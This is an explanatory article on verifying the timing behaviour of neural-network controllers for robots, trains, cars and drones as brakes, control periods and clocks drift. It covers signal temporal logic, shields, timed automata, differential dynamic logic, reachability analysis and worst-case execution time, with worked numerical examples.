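# Verifying timing-dependent behaviour of learned systems under drifting operating conditions

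## What does correct timing mean for a learned system, and what can drift?

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine and gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. The training usually produces the weights of a neural network. Researchers have put such controllers in robot arms, drones and model racing cars, where when the machine acts matters as much as what it does. A car that brakes correctly but half a second late can still hit an obstacle. A timed requirement states in numbers that the machine must react within a set time, stop before a certain point, or hold a value for a certain period.

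Verification means establishing that a system meets its requirements, by proof, testing or checks during operation. For a learned controller, the result can go out of date even if the weights stay the same, because the operating conditions change. These are the physical and computing circumstances in which the system runs. Drift is a change in these conditions over time, normally a gradual one. For example, brakes wear, a robot has to lift heavier loads, or a processor slows down because it is hot or because another program is competing for it.

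### The control loop

Digital controllers work in a cycle. Sensors measure the state of the machine, a program computes an action, the motors or brakes carry it out, and the controller waits until the next cycle is due. The control period is the time between two successive decisions. Latency is the time from a measurement to the action based on it. One can change without the other. For example, a controller may issue a command every 100 milliseconds while each command uses a camera image that is 40 milliseconds old. In practice, both quantities vary from one cycle to the next, and engineers call this variation jitter.

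Those figures come from a real robot arm described in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A neural network trained in simulation controls the arm as it inserts pegs and fits furniture parts together, choosing a target position ten times a second. The system has roughly 40 milliseconds of latency, of which about 30 are between the cameras and the computer, 5 are for processing the data and 5 are for running the network. A conventional lower-level loop converts the network's latest target position into joint torques 500 times a second.

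A learned component can also work in the measuring stage of the cycle, where a network estimates a distance from a camera image, or it can replace an older controller entirely. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that replace model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step and therefore needs a lot of computing.

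### Three places where time enters

Wear does not affect the time bounds in a requirement, but the people who set them can change them. For example, a factory that moves a robot from a fenced cell to a floor where people walk may cut the permitted reaction time from two seconds to one. A controller that passed its tests under the old limit can then fail, even though its weights and motions are unchanged.

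The physical system has its own time constants. How soon a vehicle stops depends on its braking rate, and how soon an arm reaches a position depends on friction, mass and motor delay. In the robot-arm study, simulated and real joints received identical commands. Their movements differed by about 7 degrees when friction, motor inertia and motor delay were set to zero in the simulator, and by less than 2 degrees after these quantities were fitted to the real arm. Even the smaller error could spoil the most delicate task, flipping a drawer. The study did not compare a new robot with a worn one, but wear changes friction, among other things.

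The third place is the controller's own period and latency. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) count a late output from a small racing car's neural controller as incorrect. The car needs a steering command every 100 milliseconds and travels 0.24 m in that time at top speed. A missed deadline introduces an error, and errors from a series of missed deadlines can accumulate and cause a crash.

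More recent experiments with a robot arm give an idea of how sensitive learned controllers are to latency. The arm moved smoothly with 40 milliseconds of latency, although its training had not varied the latency. When the researchers slowed the network's own computation to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and its performance fell substantially. If the camera and processing delays did not change, the total latency was about 95 milliseconds, almost a whole control period.

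*Homeward* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated robots that receive 20 commands a second. Policies (learned controllers that map observations to actions) lost 15 to 48 points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old, because a plan made from a position the robot has already left repeats motion it has already carried out. The paper also tested policies that used its own correction method. These lost 38 to 70 points when they acted on old observations, but at most 3.7 when the robot held its pose during the quarter second. In these tasks, most of the loss therefore came from moving on old information rather than from waiting, but a train or a car cannot always hold still.

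According to the analysis in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), retraining the controller is only a partial fix. Retraining changes the weights but not the time each decision takes, which depends on the network's architecture and the computer. The retrained policy therefore still works from observations at least as many control steps old as before. If the state changes at a known, constant rate, the policy can learn to extrapolate and entirely remove the error caused by the delay, but it cannot extrapolate to an event that has not yet reached its sensors.

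### A timed requirement as a formula

Take the requirement "whenever the distance falls below 10 m, the speed falls below 1 m/s within 2 s". To check it by machine one needs a form without ambiguity, and signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual choice. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic of this kind for continuous signals. A formula starts from comparisons such as v < 1 and combines them with "not", "and", "if … then", and with operators that carry a time interval. G, "always", demands that a condition hold at every moment of the interval; F, "eventually", demands that it hold at one moment at least. With d for distance and v for speed, the requirement becomes

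G ( d < 10 → F[0,2] ( v < 1 ) )

The language can also require a signal to stay within a range for a minimum time. In an example from a later paper by Maler and Ničković, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300.

A robustness value measures how close a signal came to violating a requirement, or how far it went past the limit, which a yes-or-no verdict does not show. The literature traces it to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). A positive value means that the signal satisfies the requirement, and a negative value means that it violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats exactly zero as inconclusive. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives an example in which a signal must never exceed 1.1. One signal scores +0.048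 because its peak is 0.048 below the limit, and another scores −0.198 because its peak is 0.198 above it.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the rules for calculating the value of longer formulas. Each comparison contributes its margin, "not" reverses the sign, "always" takes the minimum over its interval and "eventually" takes the maximum. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so its value is the larger of the values of "not P" and Q. In the example, these are d − 10, the margin by which the trigger stays off, and 1 minus the lowest speed in the next two seconds.

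The table below shows a made-up example of a vehicle slowing down in front of an obstacle, sampled once a second. The last two rows are included only to provide speeds for the windows that open at 2 and 3 s.

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 10 | 1 − lowest v in next 2 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
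| 3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | −2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.6 | | | |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.2 | | | |

The robustness value for "always" is the smallest entry in the last column, 0.4, so the vehicle passes. With weaker brakes, the speeds might instead be 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9 m/s. The distance at 2 s is then 8.6 m, the lowest speed in the following two seconds is 1.3 m/s, and the robustness value drops to −0.3. The controller may have sent the same commands in both runs.

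The value can improve even when the braking does not. If the second, slower stop starts 1.3 m further back, the distance at 2 s becomes 9.9 m and the value improves to −0.1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is now one that keeps the trigger from firing. Yamaguchi and colleagues show the same effect with an unanswered request. The ordinary value is −1, the distance from the request to its threshold, while the response falls short by 2. Their tool can hold the inputs fixed and measure the response alone.

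Sampling also affects the margin. If the speed in the table changes linearly between samples, the distance passes 10 m at about 1.55 s, between two rows, and the true margin over continuous time is only about 0.1. The margin is not in seconds, so a value of −0.3 does not show that the weakened vehicle gets below 1 m/s about 0.75 s after the deadline that the table's method sets. Tumova and colleagues use a separate measure, temporal robustness, for tolerance to delays.

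### A train that has to stop

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example that illustrates how physical time constants and the control period interact. A train must stop before a point on the track assigned by the network's scheduler. In each cycle the driver, which may be a learned program, either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and the next decision comes at most T seconds later. The problem is to determine when the train may accelerate.

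Suppose it does, starting at speed v. In the worst case it accelerates for the full T seconds and covers vT + AT²/2. It then travels at v + AT, and a stop from that speed takes (v + AT)²/(2B). Acceleration is therefore safe only if the distance left is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The proof relies on the train still being able to stop in time after every cycle if it brakes fully from then on. Both braking and accelerating under the rule preserve this condition. Because T is an upper limit on cycle length, the proof also covers shorter cycles, so it still holds under jitter as long as no cycle exceeds T.

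At v = 20 m/s, with A = B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the rule requires 241 m. The table shows the distance required after drift.

| Condition | Travel while accelerating (m) | Braking distance (m) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 20.5 | 220.5 | 241 |
| Braking weakens to 0.8 m/s² | 20.5 | 275.6 | about 296 |
| Period lengthens to 2 s | 42 | 242 | 284 |
| Both | 42 | 302.5 | 344.5 |

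A rule fixed at 241 m is unsafe after either change. If the train accelerates with exactly 241 m left, it overshoots the stopping point by 55 m with the weak brakes and by 43 m with the long period, passing it at more than 9 m/s in both cases. Together, the two changes add 103.5 m, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

The two cases do differ in whether immediate full braking can still stop the train in time, which matters for any safety device. With the long period, a train that brakes at once from 20 m/s still stops in 200 m, so full braking still works and only the rule for when to use it is wrong. With the weak brakes, even an immediate stop takes 250 m, so at 241 m the train can no longer stop in time.

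### Drift and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data encountered in operation. It often accompanies drift, but it can also be present from the start of operation, as when a policy trained in a frictionless simulator first runs on a real arm. Drift can also occur within the range that training covered. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* varied joint friction by 20 percent in either direction during training, so a joint whose friction rises by 10 percent has drifted but remains within that range.

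Training on varied conditions helps, up to a point. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 learning methods designed for robustness and reports evaluations under 273 disturbance settings, using a toolbox that includes altered dynamics and delays in the control loop. The robust methods did better on average than the standard ones, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. An engineer who chooses a method for its robustness to changed dynamics would therefore be wise to test it under the particular change expected.

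### Certificates, shields and monitors

A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that proves safety without the need to compute every path the system could take. The approach comes from *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), which uses it to prove that no path from a given starting set reaches the unsafe region, or to put an upper bound on the probability that one does. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for random disturbances. In this version, the function is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and satisfies a non-increase condition, which means that its expected value does not rise from one step to the next.

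If a system starts where such a function equals 0.01, it stays safe forever with a probability of at least 99 percent. Only the non-increase condition depends on the system's dynamics, so it is the one that may fail when drift changes them. The 99 percent bound then no longer follows, although the system may still be safe.

A shield is a runtime component that replaces a controller's action when it cannot show the action to be safe. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield treats the controller as a black box and interferes as little as possible. The train rule can serve as a simple shield. It lets a learned driver optimise for speed or comfort, but checks each request to accelerate against the distance left and applies the fallback, full braking, if that distance is too short. This protects against mistakes in the network but not against a wrong value of B or T in the rule, so Feng and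 colleagues also estimate the real braking response during operation.

A runtime monitor observes a running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails or is likely to fail. Another part of the system has to act on the alarm. The condition may be an STL requirement or an assumption behind a proof, such as a minimum braking rate. Whether a requirement with "within 2 s" holds depends on what happens after the trigger, so a monitor that waits for all the evidence may give its verdict two seconds later.

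### What kind of assurance

People use "verified" for claims of different strength. The strongest claims hold for every condition in a stated range. The train rule holds in this sense for all cycles up to T, and a proof that assumes braking of at least 0.8 m/s² and periods of up to 2 s could widen that range. But a train travelling at 20 m/s would then need 344.5 m clear before accelerating, even with new brakes (bottom row of the table).

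Where chance plays a part, the guarantee may instead hold with a stated probability. Feng and colleagues start from a tolerated probability of failure, typically around one in a million, and deduct from it each time the system draws a conclusion from noisy measurements. This running total is essential because limiting the risk of each action separately may not keep the overall risk within its limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine shields that only limit how much each action may raise the risk. In their example, such a shield permits two successive actions whose combined risk exceeds the overall limit of 10 percent. They also stress that a shield makes decisions safe within the assumed model. Drift is a departure from that model, and the stated probability does not include the chance of it.

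A test covers only the runs that took place, so it cannot rule out a slower run later. Pearce and colleagues timed their racing car's network both ways, which allows a direct comparison. On a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, the longest of a million runs of their code took 1.4 milliseconds, well within the car's limit of 100 milliseconds. A popular software package for neural networks averaged under 0.1 milliseconds on the same computer, but its slowest run took 2.3 milliseconds.

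Analysis of the code gave an execution-time bound of 82.83 milliseconds on a much slower processor designed to make execution times predictable. This bound holds for every input when the clock runs at 50 MHz. If the clock drops to 40 MHz and the number of clock cycles stays the same, the bound rises to about 103.5 milliseconds, and the car can miss its deadline.

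## Can a proof made before deployment cover a whole range of conditions?

For the racing car's network, an engineer can extend the execution-time bound from a single clock speed to a range. With the number of clock cycles again fixed, a faster clock only shortens the computation, so the engineer only needs to calculate the bound at the slowest speed. At 42 MHz the network needs at most about 98.6 milliseconds, so it meets its deadline at every speed from 42 to 50 MHz.

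Most proofs for a range are harder than this. An uncertain braking rate or load changes how the machine moves, the motion changes the network's next input, and the effects build up over many cycles. The worst case may also be a value between the ends of the range, or one that keeps changing. Researchers mainly use three methods. Timed automata describe the order and timing of events, differential dynamic logic describes physical motion with symbols in place of numbers, and reachability analysis calculates with whole sets of states.

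### Timed automata and drifting clocks

A timed automaton is a model with a finite number of locations, such as "waiting for an image" or "braking", and a few clocks that each measure the time since their last reset. Conditions on the clocks determine how long the system may stay in a location and when it may move to another. Because clock values are real numbers, the model has infinitely many states. However, a program can group states that allow the same moves and search the groups for a path to an error location. UPPAAL is a widely used program that does this.

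Such a model can describe the schedule around a network: when images arrive, how long the computation may take and when a fallback must start. It cannot represent the network's weights or the physics of a car.

The standard theory assumes that all clocks run at exactly the same speed. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (Kordy, Langerak and Polderman, 2010) instead uses a definition by Puri in which each clock may advance by any amount between (1−ε)t and (1+ε)t while t seconds pass. "Clock drift" in this literature therefore means any error in a clock's speed, even a constant one. With ε = 0.0001, a clock gains or loses up to 0.36 seconds an hour, so two clocks can differ by up to 0.72 seconds after an hour without a reset. Over a control period of 100 milliseconds, the difference is at most 0.02 milliseconds.

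Puri showed that even such small errors can make new states reachable. In Kordy and colleagues' example, a system with two clocks, x and y, alternates between two locations, here called P and Q.

- It must leave P by the time x reads 2, and it resets x as it leaves.
- It may leave Q once y reads 2, and it resets y as it leaves.
- It first enters P with x at 1 and y at 0.

With perfect clocks, the system spends at most one second in P, so y is at most 1 when it enters Q. It must then stay in Q for at least another second, during which x rises from 0 to at least 1. So x is at least 1 whenever the system returns to P. The system can reach the model's error location only if it enters P with x below 1, which a proof that assumes perfect clocks rules out.

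If x runs slow and y runs fast, each by 0.01 percent, the value of x on entering P can fall by about 0.0004 in every round. After some 2,500 rounds, or 83 minutes, it can reach 0, which makes the error location reachable. Clocks that are a hundred times more accurate only delay the error by a factor of a hundred. The original proof is therefore correct only for ε = 0.

Finding how large ε may be means treating it as an unknown parameter. Kordy and colleagues cite a result that checking timed automata with unknown parameters is undecidable, even with only three clocks and one parameter. No algorithm can answer the question for every such model, although a program may still succeed on a particular one.

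Puri avoids this problem by asking which states remain reachable however small the drift is, which an algorithm can always compute. If these include an error state, the design can fail on any real clock. If they don't, the design can tolerate some positive amount of drift, but the calculation does not show how much.

Kordy and colleagues applied a prototype based on this idea to a protocol that keeps sound and pictures together. The protocol requires a sound packet exactly every 30 milliseconds, and a watchdog timer reports an error if the packet is not there when its clock reads 30. If the source has its own clock, and that clock is slower by any amount, the packet comes too late. Each picture may come up to 5 milliseconds early or late, but this tolerance does not help against a difference that builds up. Pictures that lose 0.2 milliseconds a second against the sound reach the permitted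 lag of 150 milliseconds after 12.5 minutes. The protocol can hold back early pictures, but it can only report an error when they are too late.

A designer can also measure how much slack the timing limits have. In *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking*, Bendík, Sencan and colleagues (2021) start from a safe model. They look for a smallest set of clock conditions that still keeps the unsafe locations unreachable, then loosen the limits in those conditions as far as safety allows. They either maximise the total change or loosen every limit by the same amount.

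Loosening a time limit only adds possible runs, so a safety proof for the loosest limit also covers every value between it and the original. For example, if a 20-second limit can be loosened to 23 seconds and the system is still provably safe, the proof also holds for 21 and 22. If a limit has no slack, the designer knows that the result depends on that exact number and can tighten the design before building it.

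Delays are often random, in which case the system must reach its goal in time with a high enough probability. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) handles models whose average rates of random events are unknown within a range. The paper's program cuts time into small steps and treats the unknown rate as one more choice that can go for or against the system, which gives upper and lower bounds on the probability. Where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the requirement is met, the program splits the range and repeats the analysis. It produces a map of the safe and unsafe parts of the range, which is more informative for a maintenance engineer than a single yes or no.

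The time steps require a lot of computation. Suppose the fastest random event happens once a second on average and the deadline is 10 seconds. Steps of 10 milliseconds then leave an uncertainty of up to 4.8 percentage points, according to the error formula that van de Glind and colleagues use. Using 1-millisecond steps cuts this to 0.5 points but takes ten times as many steps. If the range also includes a rate twice as high, the uncertainty with 10-millisecond steps rises to about 18 points, so a wider range needs finer steps. The conversion into time steps was also the main bottleneck in their experiments.

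### Proofs with symbols in place of numbers

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for programs that interact with physical motion. A model in dL mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. Quantities such as the braking rate and the control period can remain symbols throughout the proof, as A, B and T do in the train rule.

The proof usually concerns a control envelope, which is a rule that says what a controller may do in each state and leaves the choice among the permitted actions open. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain this with a deliberately simple car on a line. The car must keep its position p above zero, the controller sets its velocity v directly, and the next decision comes at most T seconds later. The envelope permits any v for which

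p + Tv > 0

Within the cycle the car moves in a straight line from p to at most p + Tv. Both ends are positive, so every position between them is too. The next cycle therefore starts with p > 0, and the same argument applies. The condition p > 0 is called an invariant because every cycle preserves it. The proof holds for any number of cycles and every positive T, so nobody has to redo it when T changes.

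This proof covers the rule but not yet a neural network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends it to networks with a method called VerSAILLE, which turns the proved envelope into a specification for the network. In the example, the network receives p and returns a velocity v, and the specification is "if p > 0, then p + Tv > 0". A separate program, a neural network verifier, searches for an input with p > 0 for which the network returns a v that makes p + Tv ≤ 0. If it proves that no such input exists, the network always stays within the envelope, and the guarantee for unlimited time applies to it too. The verifier does not have to analyse the car's motion, because the dL proof already covers it.

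The search has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs, so the engineer must choose a number for T before running it. Take a network that returns v = −5p. With T = 0.1 s, the position at the end of the cycle is at least half its starting value, so the network passes, and the result also covers all shorter periods. With T = 0.2 s, the car can reach zero, and the network fails for every input. If the control period grows longer than the number used in the check, the envelope proof still holds, but the engineer must check the network again.

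Realistic specifications are more complicated than this one because stopping distances contain the square of the speed and the rules distinguish many cases. Existing verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore add a second method, Mosaic, which divides the input space into regions, replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and passes the pieces to an existing verifier. The approximations can produce false alarms, which Mosaic removes by checking each suspected violation against the original condition with an exact solver. This is possible because these networks are piecewise linear, so the network reduces to a linear formula around the suspected violation. For the aircraft example below, rewriting the specification directly could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

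In the aircraft example, the networks advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each has 270 neurons. The check covered every situation within a wide range of heights and speeds, as long as the other aircraft flies level, and was split into eight cases according to the previous advice. Two cases passed, after 17 and 21 minutes. The other six failed, and listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one failure, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues also let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found failures even in the two cases that had passed.

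The reported limit was about 270 neurons for properties that must hold over a network's whole input range. Worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and networks that process camera images have far more than 270.

### A car whose brakes and control period may vary

The highway study by Prebet and colleagues is closer to the problem of drift. One car follows another in a single lane and must never hit it. As with the train, the control period may vary up to a maximum of T. The brakes always deliver at least a stated minimum, but the braking rate may change at any decision. The car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment.

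Let v be the speed of the following car and w that of the car in front, b the weakest braking that the following car can rely on, and B the strongest braking of the car in front. To hold its speed for one more cycle, the following car needs a clear gap of more than

vT + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The following car must be able to travel for a full cycle and then stop with weak brakes behind a car that has stopped with strong ones. The rule uses b even if the following car is currently braking harder, because its brakes may be weaker in the next cycle. The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with B = 8 m/s².

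| Weakest braking relied on (m/s²) | Longest control period (s) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.5 | about 34 |
| 4 | 0.5 | about 71 |
| 4 | 1.0 | about 86 |

The symbolic proof is the same in all four rows. KeYmaera X, the program that checks dL proofs, took between one second and two minutes on each of the study's proofs. Most of the effort is the human work of writing the model and finding the invariants.

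The networks did much worse than the rule. Prebet and colleagues trained one in a standard highway simulator, and the verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. They then ran the simulator from one situation in each region. The network's car crashed in 538 runs when the car in front drove normally and in 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Braking in time would have prevented every crash. In the simulator, other cars rarely brake hard and the network's car always has full braking power, so the training includes no examples of worn brakes.

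For a second attempt, they used a smaller network of two 16-neuron layers and made other cars brake suddenly much more often during training. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking rate at 5 m/s². The new network completed 1,000 test runs in hard-braking traffic without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes in the same kind of traffic. In 40 of these situations, the car hit the one in front even under full braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these 40 crashes, and they disappeared with a finer step.

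The same network had no crashes in testing but thousands in verification because the tests drew typical situations, while the verifier searched for bad ones. Uncertainty about the brakes cannot explain the second network's failure, because the check assumed a single known braking rate.

The study also found a mismatch between the simulator and the specification that no range of parameters could cover. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. Under the specification, braking always slows the car, so the researchers had to train new networks with a different setting before the proof could apply to them.

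### Following a set of states through one cycle

Reachability analysis takes a set of possible initial states and, without needing an invariant, calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. If the reachable set includes no unsafe states at any time up to the end of the calculation, the system is safe for that period.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation for a neural controller. Each cycle starts with a set of possible states, which the program passes through the network to get a set that contains every command the network could give. It then pairs the states with the commands. Because the controller holds its command until the next decision, the program solves the equations of motion with constant commands for one control period.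 This gives the set of states at the next decision and the states passed through on the way, which matter because a car can hit something between two decisions. The program then drops the old commands and starts the next cycle.

Computing exact sets is rarely practical, because passing a set through a network with v neurons can split it into as many as 2^v pieces, which is more than a million for 20 neurons. Tools therefore replace each neuron's response with a simple curve and add a margin wide enough to contain the error. The resulting set includes every possible outcome, along with some that can't occur. The next cycle starts from this enlarged set and enlarges it further.

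A program's computed range for a variable can grow quickly if it tracks each variable separately. Let x be the distance from a target, somewhere between −1 and 1. In each cycle the controller commands a correction u = −0.5x, and the new distance is x + u, so the distance halves. Suppose a program stores only the intervals −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and does not record that u always has the opposite sign to x. It must then allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its new interval for x runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten cycles the interval runs from about −58 to 58, while the real distance is below 0.001.

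An uncertain parameter makes this worse. If the motor delivers between 80 and 120 percent of each correction, the real distance still shrinks by at least 40 percent per cycle, but the careless interval now grows by 60 percent per cycle and reaches ±110 after ten. Good tools avoid most of this growth. Kochdumper and colleagues describe states and commands with a shared set of variables, which preserves the connection between them. According to their comparison, losing such connections was a main weakness of one competing tool.

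### Unknown but constant, or changing during the run

If an uncertain parameter stays fixed during the run, the program can treat it as an additional state whose rate of change is zero, as it treats the command during a control period. If the parameter can change during the run, the program can treat it as a disturbance that may take any value in its interval at any moment.

For a car that brakes to a stop, it makes no difference whether the proof treats an uncertain condition as constant or as varying, because the longest stop is the one with the weakest brakes throughout. It makes a great difference for other systems, such as a weight on a frictionless spring whose stiffness is uncertain by 10 percent either way. If the weight is pulled out by 1 cm and released, it never swings further than 1 cm at any constant stiffness. But if the spring is stiff whenever the weight moves inwards and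 soft whenever it moves outwards, the swing grows to 1.22 cm after one full cycle and 2.7 cm after five. Tests or proofs that cover every constant stiffness would miss this growth.

Whether a proof should treat a quantity as constant but unknown or let it change freely depends on what causes the change. Latency and the control period should be allowed to change freely because of jitter. Brakes barely wear during a single stop, so a constant but unknown value describes their condition well in a calculation that covers 20 seconds. If the proof let their condition change freely, it would have to cover changes that wear cannot produce, and it could fail because of those changes.

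A middle option is to treat the parameter as a state that can change only slowly. This suits slow drift best, but it adds a dimension to every set. A guarantee for unlimited time has to allow the parameter to change in some way, because even slow wear adds up. The highway proof does this by letting the braking rate vary within its bounds at every decision.

### What the tools can handle

A verification tool's speed on one system is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will succeed on another. In the comparison by Kochdumper and colleagues, their tool took 7 seconds to verify an aircraft model with 12 state variables and a network of three 100-neuron layers, while one older tool took 29 seconds and another failed. On a much smaller benchmark, with two state variables, their tool failed where a competitor succeeded in 3 seconds.

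*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests the verification tools on a problem that was not designed to suit them. The drone is a few centimetres across and modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and a tiny neural network, with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 neurons, sets the size of the shift every half second. The drone should glide along a straight sloping line.

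The reachability tool handled the network easily, but not the aerodynamics. The equations of motion contain so many nonlinear terms that the researchers had to simplify them before the tool would run. Even then, the reachable sets tended to grow exponentially after a few steps. The calculation worked only with 0.01-second steps and a starting set cut into slices, and some runs took more than 8 hours for 20 seconds of flight.

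The starting set was narrow. The drone's height could vary between 1.43 and 4.29 units, but its speeds, angle and horizontal position each had a single exact value. When the researchers widened the starting set in several dimensions, the set grew explosively. Within these limits, a network trained to resist small input errors provably came within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, and an ordinary one did not.

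The researchers also checked the network on its own, without the equations of motion. They tried to prove that it always pitches the drone down when the drone is too far above the line, but they could prove this only for drones at least 27 to 46 units above it, depending on the training method. The horizontal position in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42 units, and the researchers call the result useless for real applications.

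All of these calculations used fixed values for the mass and the aerodynamic constants. Treating an unknown mass as an additional constant state would have given the sets width in a second dimension, which is what made them explode. The same tool therefore seems unlikely to cover years of wear on this drone, although it might handle more uncertainty in a system with simpler physics.

The annual tool competition ARCH-COMP has a category for neural network controllers, with benchmarks that include pendulums, a quadcopter and a spacecraft that docks with another. Kessler and colleagues report that no tool could verify the docking benchmark in the 2024 round, though tools may have improved in the two years since. They point out that the benchmarks have simpler equations than their drone, so success in the competition would not show that the tools can handle a machine like it.

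### The price of a wide range

The main objection to such proofs is that covering years of wear requires a wide range of conditions, which may allow no proof at all or only a very cautious controller. If the highway proof has to cover brakes whose maximum deceleration may fall from 8 to 4 m/s², the car must keep 71 m clear instead of 15 m, and like the train, it must do so even when its brakes are new. In dense traffic, other drivers would soon fill that gap.

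Prebet and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They wanted to start the simulated car only in situations from which the rule could guarantee safety. Too few situations qualified in the simulator's normal traffic, so they had to reduce the number of cars.

When the car started from a safe situation, though, caution had little downside. The researchers used the envelope as a shield around their first network. In traffic where the car in front braked hard and the following car had only its weakest brakes, the unshielded network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs and the shielded one in none. The shielded car also scored about three times as high on the simulator's own measure of good driving, presumably mostly because it didn't crash. For now this looks like the more practical use of an advance proof, because the rule can cover a wide range of conditions without a proof about the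 network.

A proof for the whole range does not depend on estimates made during operation. A system that measures its own brakes and adjusts its rule can keep a shorter gap, but it can also measure wrongly or notice a change too late. With a fixed range, the guarantee holds even if the brakes weaken between decisions, provided they stay above the minimum.

The reply is strongest where physics or regular maintenance puts a firm limit on the parameter and the range is modest. A control period with a guaranteed upper bound is a good candidate. Braking is a weaker one, because the minimum deceleration is an assumption about how the car will be used and serviced. If wear reduces deceleration below 4 m/s², the proof no longer applies, and the car will keep following the same rule unless an inspection or a monitor finds the fault.

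## What if the controller's own timing changes?

A proof that covers every control period up to T applies only if the computer never takes longer than T. The controller's program only partly determines this, because a hot or shared processor slows it down and a busy network delays messages. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured each part of the delay for a robot arm that carries out 15 commands a second and gets them from a model on another machine. The model takes 76 to 80 milliseconds, the local network adds 34 to 40, and data processing and writing to disk add 10 to 20. The total of 122 to 140 milliseconds is about two control periods, and more than a third of it comes from outside the neural network.

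### How long can one decision take?

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest time it can take on a given processor for any input. Measurements cannot establish it, so static timing analysis traces every path through the code, adds up the maximum number of clock cycles for each instruction on the path, and takes the largest total.

Simple neural networks ought to suit this method, since they carry out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. The difficulty lies in the software and hardware around them. Pearce and colleagues say that the analysis must be able to trace all paths through the software, and that the processor must have predictable instruction times. Tracing all paths becomes very hard with an interpreter, an operating system or general-purpose code that can run many different networks.

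Their 2020 tool meets the first condition by turning a trained network into a plain C program that runs only that network, with a fixed number of repetitions in every loop and no operating system. To meet the second, they used Patmos, a research processor whose caches (small, fast memories) make it easier to predict how long the program waits for data.

This method gave the bound of about 83 milliseconds for the racing car's network, which has 24,320 connections. The bound holds only for fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a set number of binary places. With floating-point arithmetic, the bound was 3,235 milliseconds, 39 times as high. The car may steer sooner than that, because the time for a floating-point operation is hard to predict and the analysis has to allow for slow cases. But the bound is too high to guarantee the deadline of 100 milliseconds.

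Image networks need more time. For LeNet-5, a small network with 60,000 parameters, the bound was 752 milliseconds even with fixed-point arithmetic. Making ten decisions a second would require a processor more than seven times as fast.

Predictable code can also be slower on average. On a Raspberry Pi, the racing car's network averaged 0.98 milliseconds with Pearce and colleagues' code, about ten times as long as with the standard package. But with the standard package, a toy network with nine connections averaged 0.027 milliseconds and took 15.1 milliseconds in its slowest run. Nine multiplications cannot take that long, so the delay must come from the surrounding software.

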